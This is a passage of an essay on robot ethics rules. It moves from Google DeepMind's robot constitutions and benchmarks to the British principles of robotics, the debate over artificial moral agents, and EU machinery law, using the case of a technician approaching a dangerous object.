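Google DeepMind researchers have written both robot constitutions and the tests that rank them, and the company also builds the models that take the tests. This can mislead people even if everyone involved is honest. If the team overlooks a hazard and its language models don't generate it, the hazard will be missing from both the rules and the questions, and the omission will not lower the score. The company also decides which scores to announce and which older model to compare them with.

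Publishing the benchmarks lets outsiders run the questions on any model they have access to and point out bad reference answers. It is harder for them to discover which questions are missing. To do that, someone has to start from a different concern, as Hundt and colleagues did with discrimination.

*ARC* calls ASIMOV-Agentic necessary but insufficient, because the benchmark tests a model's behaviour without certifying a complete robot or settling what that robot may do at a given site. One hospital might let a robot carry medicines to the wards while another keeps it in the laundry, and neither could choose its policy from a benchmark score. These gaps are real, though finding them also supports *ARC*'s case for its own certification and authorisation schemes, which are meant to fill them.

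The developers don't claim that a constitution is enough. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* compares the company's safeguards to slices of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, but together they stop most accidents. Some safeguards are semantic, such as a model's refusal to do something dangerous, while others are physical or concern how people operate the robots.

AutoRT already combined its constitution with other safeguards. Its robots stopped moving if the force on a joint became too high, and each had an emergency stop button. A person kept them in sight unless barriers closed off the area. The constitution prohibited the robots from touching sharp objects, but during normal operation the staff also removed dangerous objects from the rooms.

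## The British principles of robotics: rules for makers instead of robots

Staff cleared dangerous objects out of AutoRT's rooms before any robot had to reason about them. Some people think most rules about robots should likewise be duties on whoever builds, sells and runs the machines. In their view, researchers are mistaken to look for a code that the robot itself can follow.

In September 2010, a British group argued that the rules should apply to the makers of robots instead of the robots. Two research councils, the EPSRC (engineering and physical sciences) and the AHRC (arts and humanities), had brought the group together from technology, industry, law, the arts and the social sciences to discuss robots in the real world. The group published its rules online in 2011. They appeared in a journal, with only small corrections, as *Principles of Robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2016).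 Alan Winfield, one of the fourteen authors, went on to build the Bristol robots.

Boden and colleagues repeat some practical objections to Asimov's laws, such as that a robot can't foresee every way a person might come to harm. But they put more weight on the objection that the laws tell robots how to behave as if they were people, whereas in real life laws have to bind the humans who design and use robots.

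The group called its rules a "living document" and meant them to start a discussion. Edwards, a technology lawyer in the group, posted an early draft headed "Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists" and wrote that the EPSRC might promote some version of it, though obviously not as "laws" (Edwards, 2010).

### The five principles

1. Nobody should design a robot solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security.
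2. Humans are the responsible agents. As far as practicable, they should design and operate robots to comply with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should design them to be safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts. Nobody should use the appearance of feelings or intentions to exploit vulnerable users, who should be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine.
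5. People should be able to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who also helped write the principles, explains in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016) that the first three correct Asimov's laws. The robot's duty not to injure people becomes a limit on what designers may build. Its duty to obey becomes people's duty to keep it within the law, and its duty to protect itself becomes the maker's duty to sell a safe and secure product.

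The limit on weapons is narrow. Arkin's armed drone would fall under the exception for national security. A kitchen robot that could stab someone would also be allowed, because stabbing is not its main purpose. Boden and colleagues compare robots to knives, which people can use to spread butter or to kill.

Boden and colleagues illustrate the duty to respect the law with a care robot that watches a vulnerable person day and night and sends the data to a hospital. The designer has to balance the medical benefit against the person's privacy and right to control their own life, which includes refusing treatment. They suggest keeping data for a limited time and fitting off-switches, but they don't say how much monitoring is too much.

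The group also deleted a phrase that would have let makers or owners build "self defence" into a robot, for example by giving it a taser to use on thieves. The group points out that this goes further than existing law.

The group found the rule about deception the hardest to word. They had in mind a robot toy whose manufacturer could take advantage of the owner's attachment by claiming that the toy has needs that cost money. According to Bryson, the academics at the meeting were strikingly unanimous that the greatest moral hazard of robots was their charisma and people's eagerness to identify with them. A company or government could exploit this by presenting a robot as responsible for something that people had done.

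The last principle takes Britain's car register, which records a keeper for each car, as its model. A robot register would help an injured person begin to find out who is responsible, although courts might still divide the liability between the designer and an owner who had modified the robot.

### An American version

A year before the British meeting, the engineers Robin Murphy and David Woods rewrote Asimov's laws for similar reasons. Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) quotes Woods as saying that the cultural view of robots "has always been anti-people, pro-robot", with people seen as the ones who make mistakes.

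Their first law forbids people to deploy a robot unless the humans and the robot, working together, meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. This is more demanding than the British phrase "as far as is practicable", but it assumes that the profession has ethical standards to meet. They also wanted robots to carry recorders like those in aircraft, and developers to plan for foreseeable problems such as a lost radio signal. They suggested that developers imagine what a group of outside experts would write about them after an accident.

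The other two laws still describe how the robot behaves. It must respond to people as their roles require, and it must be able to protect itself as long as it can hand over control smoothly. Under the law about roles, a robot could ignore a hacker, or politely ask someone who had exceeded their authority to have a superior confirm the order.

A tester could observe whether a robot did these things, so the two laws are more useful to an engineer than most of the British principles. But they also bring back the old disputes. Emma is a patient, may be the robot's owner, and lives in the house where it works. A designer who wants the robot to respond to her "role" has to decide which of these counts when she asks for a drink.

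### The technician and the dangerous object

The British principles can be applied to the case of the technician who walks towards object A to repair it while a nearby robot works out whether to block her path. The principle about weapons doesn't apply here. The table shows what the other four principles settle.

| Principle | What it settles | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Comply with law and rights | The designer must consider her privacy and her right to run her own life | Whether that right outweighs her safety here |
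| Be safe and secure | The robot should not knock her over, and outsiders should not be able to reverse its rules | How near to A is too near |
| Don't exploit users by deception | She can find out that it is a machine and what it is for | Whether it may bluff to make her stop |
| Make the responsible person known | She can find out whom to complain to | How maker and owner share the blame |

The principles mostly establish who is responsible for the robot's decision. Boden and colleagues write that people will always value human safety above a machine's, which would justify ranking Asimov's first law above his third. But the principles impose no duty to rescue anyone, and they include no rule for choosing whom to rescue when a robot can reach only one of two people.

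A designer who took the duty of safety seriously might not need the robot to decide. The owner of the workshop could put a fence around A, or switch it off and give the technician the key. Removing the danger in this way is often the best solution, but the Bristol experiments could not have used it because the danger was there to test the robot. It is also less useful for a stove, which has to be hot, or for a road.

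If the danger can't be removed, someone still has to decide what the robot does when a person approaches the danger. Choosing to have the robot do nothing is also choosing a rule. Boden and colleagues accept that people make these choices when they write that people can design robots' actions to obey human laws. The human whom their principles hold responsible for a robot's rules still has to write those rules.

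### The case against moral machines

Some critics would rather not have robots reason about ethics at all. van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, examined six reasons that machine ethicists give for building artificial moral agents, which are machines with moral reasoning of their own:

- Such machines are inevitable.
- They would prevent harm.
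- The public needs them in order to trust robots.
- They would prevent immoral use.
- They would reason about morality better than humans do.
- Building them would help people understand human morality.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins concluded that these reasons are inadequate. They want commercial development of such machines to stop until machine ethicists find better reasons for it.

The argument depends partly on a distinction between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role. One example is Corti, a program that advises a human on whether a caller may be having a heart attack. The situation is morally charged, but the human makes the decision. Another example is therapy dogs, which do good in care homes without any moral reasoning. A robot that sounds an alarm when someone approaches A could likewise save lives without representing any ethical rules. Moor would call it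 an implicit ethical agent, and on this view people may not need robots to be any other kind.

Bryson's worry about charisma supports the same conclusion. If a company says that its robot made an ethical decision, customers may blame the robot instead of the company, and the phrase "ethical robot" adds to this danger. But the 2019 robot's log would make the excuse harder to sustain, because it records which rule applied, and someone must have written that rule. A manufacturer could more easily blame a robot that had learned its behaviour from examples.

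### What machine ethicists reply

Poulsen and colleagues, the machine ethicists who answered the critique, agree on little except that the research is worth doing. Susan and Michael Anderson accept the distinction about moral roles but reply that autonomous machines are already on the way and that their actions will matter ethically, often when nobody's life is at stake. They also write that an ethical machine would lack the qualities that make humans morally responsible. They welcome this because they want its designers and builders to take the blame for its behaviour.

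So the Andersons agree with the British group about responsibility. A robot can compute with ethical rules while a human remains responsible for them, just as a company is responsible for the prices its software calculates.

The philosopher Fabio Fossa objects more directly that if a task requires moral judgement when a person does it, anyone who hands the whole task to an autonomous machine also hands over that judgement. This objection doesn't apply to Corti, because a human makes the decision. It is harder to avoid with a robot that looks after an old man overnight, since he may refuse his medicine when nobody else is in the house.

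Fossa's point is hard to answer for tasks like that one, but it doesn't show that the robot has to do the reasoning. The makers could decide in advance that the robot always calls a nurse, and build in only that rule. Such a robot would be simpler and easier to test than an explicit ethical agent. That single rule would still be a code of ethics, though, and the old man might well object to it.

Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, reviewed the arguments for and against building artificial moral agents and found strong reasons to keep developing them responsibly. They think robots will need moral skills as they become more involved in people's social lives. They would also like to replace blanket arguments with a discussion of which machines suit which purposes. That seems right, because a machine that suits a phone line with a human operator may not suit a bedroom without one.

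In a talk summarised by Robohub in 2013, Winfield went over the five principles for roboticists and then described how to build a robot that would act on two of Asimov's laws. He concluded that people should try to build ethical robots, and that the benefits far outweighed the hazards. One hazard was that people might think a robot with some moral agency deserved rights. By the 2019 reply, he treated the work as science meant to find out whether a computer can model moral behaviour, and he remained sceptical about using such robots in the real world.

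Drafting the principles and then building the robots is consistent, because the principles don't forbid a robot to use ethical rules. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want to halt commercial development, which Winfield's laboratory was not doing. Winfield disagrees with them mostly about whether the experiments are worth doing.

### Principles from living with a robot

Others still want to replace Asimov's laws with principles that cover robots as well as their makers. The programme of We Robot (2026), a conference held in Berlin that April, includes *Reimagining the Three Laws of Robots*, by Tomomi Ota of Shiga University and Rikiya Yamamoto of the Robot Friendly Project. According to netwars' *The railway and the balloon* (2026), Ota had lived with a Pepper humanoid robot and taken it shopping, to restaurants and on public transport. She and Yamamoto argue that principles should come from such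 practical experience, and they propose mutual respect, social membership and co-evolution.

Experience reveals problems that a committee might miss. For example, one Pepper robot that worked as a greeter had broken fingers because its makers had not built it to withstand handshakes. But the three principles are even less specific than the British ones. A robot could show respect for the technician either by stopping her or by letting her past.

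Ota's attachment to her Pepper robot conflicts with the British view that robots are simply tools. When someone offered to upgrade it, which would apparently have meant replacing its head, she refused in shock. Her reaction is easy to understand, but Boden and colleagues feared that a manufacturer could exploit this sort of attachment. A company that knew how she felt could charge her a good deal to keep the old head working.

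AJung Moon, who reported the lift survey, has counted over a hundred such lists and frameworks since 2018, according to netwars. Many of them probably overlap, but writing rules for people instead of robots has not produced a single accepted list either.

### What standards bodies and lawmakers have agreed

The British principles had some practical effect. The British Standards Institution incorporated them into its BS 8611 guide in 2016 and revised the guide in 2023. It advises designers to look for ethical hazards, such as deception or loss of privacy, as they already do for physical ones, and then to reduce the risks. Manufacturers do not have to follow it.

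IEEE 7001, a 2021 standard from the engineering association IEEE, sets out levels of transparency that a tester can check, with separate scales for groups such as users and accident investigators. A robot could score well by explaining its actions clearly, even if those actions were seriously wrong.

European law is stricter because it binds manufacturers. The EU's new Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027, according to CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, points out that it covers robot autonomy and the interaction between humans and robots. The text on EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, includes these requirements for machines that can change their own behaviour and work with some autonomy:

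- The control system must not make the machine act outside its "defined task and movement space".
- People must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe.
- Software that performs a safety function must allow data on its safety decisions to be recorded and kept for a year.
- Where relevant, the machine must respond to people appropriately and tell its operators what it is going to do and why.

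Manufacturers must also protect safety-critical software from tampering, make the machine collect evidence of any changes to its software, and prevent changes to its settings or rules that could create a hazard. Winfield, who worried about hackers and adjustable ethics, would presumably welcome these requirements.

None of these standards or laws gives a robot a rule for choosing between two actions. The limit on task and movement comes closest, but the manufacturer defines the task. Suppose a company sold the Bristol robot for deliveries. The regulation would require the company to address hazards the robot itself may create. Object A is not one of them, so nothing in these requirements seems to oblige the robot to rescue anybody. If the robot left its route to block the technician, it might even be acting outside its defined task, unless the company had included rescue in that task.

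She might not be entitled to an explanation either. The regulation defines operators as the people who run, maintain, clean, repair or move the machine. The technician has come to repair A, so she isn't an operator of the robot.

The EU's AI Act was going to add further requirements for machinery that relies on AI for safety, but in July 2026 an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took machinery out of most of the Act. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, from a German commission on workplace safety and standards, describes this as a late change that was long contentious. Under the text on EUR-Lex, the European Commission must instead add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. Until the Regulation has its own standards for these requirements, manufacturers can show compliance by meeting the standards written for the AI Act.

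Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, object that this leaves workers in uncertainty for two years, and that standards can't create protections that the law doesn't guarantee. The same amending law also postponed the Act's rules for AI in other products to August 2028. Makers of those products can already read the requirements they will have to meet, but the Commission has not yet written the ones for machinery.

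Ståhl and Romani imagine a forklift whose AI is supposed to brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, the system fails to recognise a person, and the truck doesn't brake. The driver and the safety representative have no record that shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. If the braking system counts as one that can change its own behaviour, the Machinery Regulation will require it to allow such data to be recorded. But only national authorities can request the data, and only to check whether the machine complies, so the driver would have to persuade an authority to ask for it.
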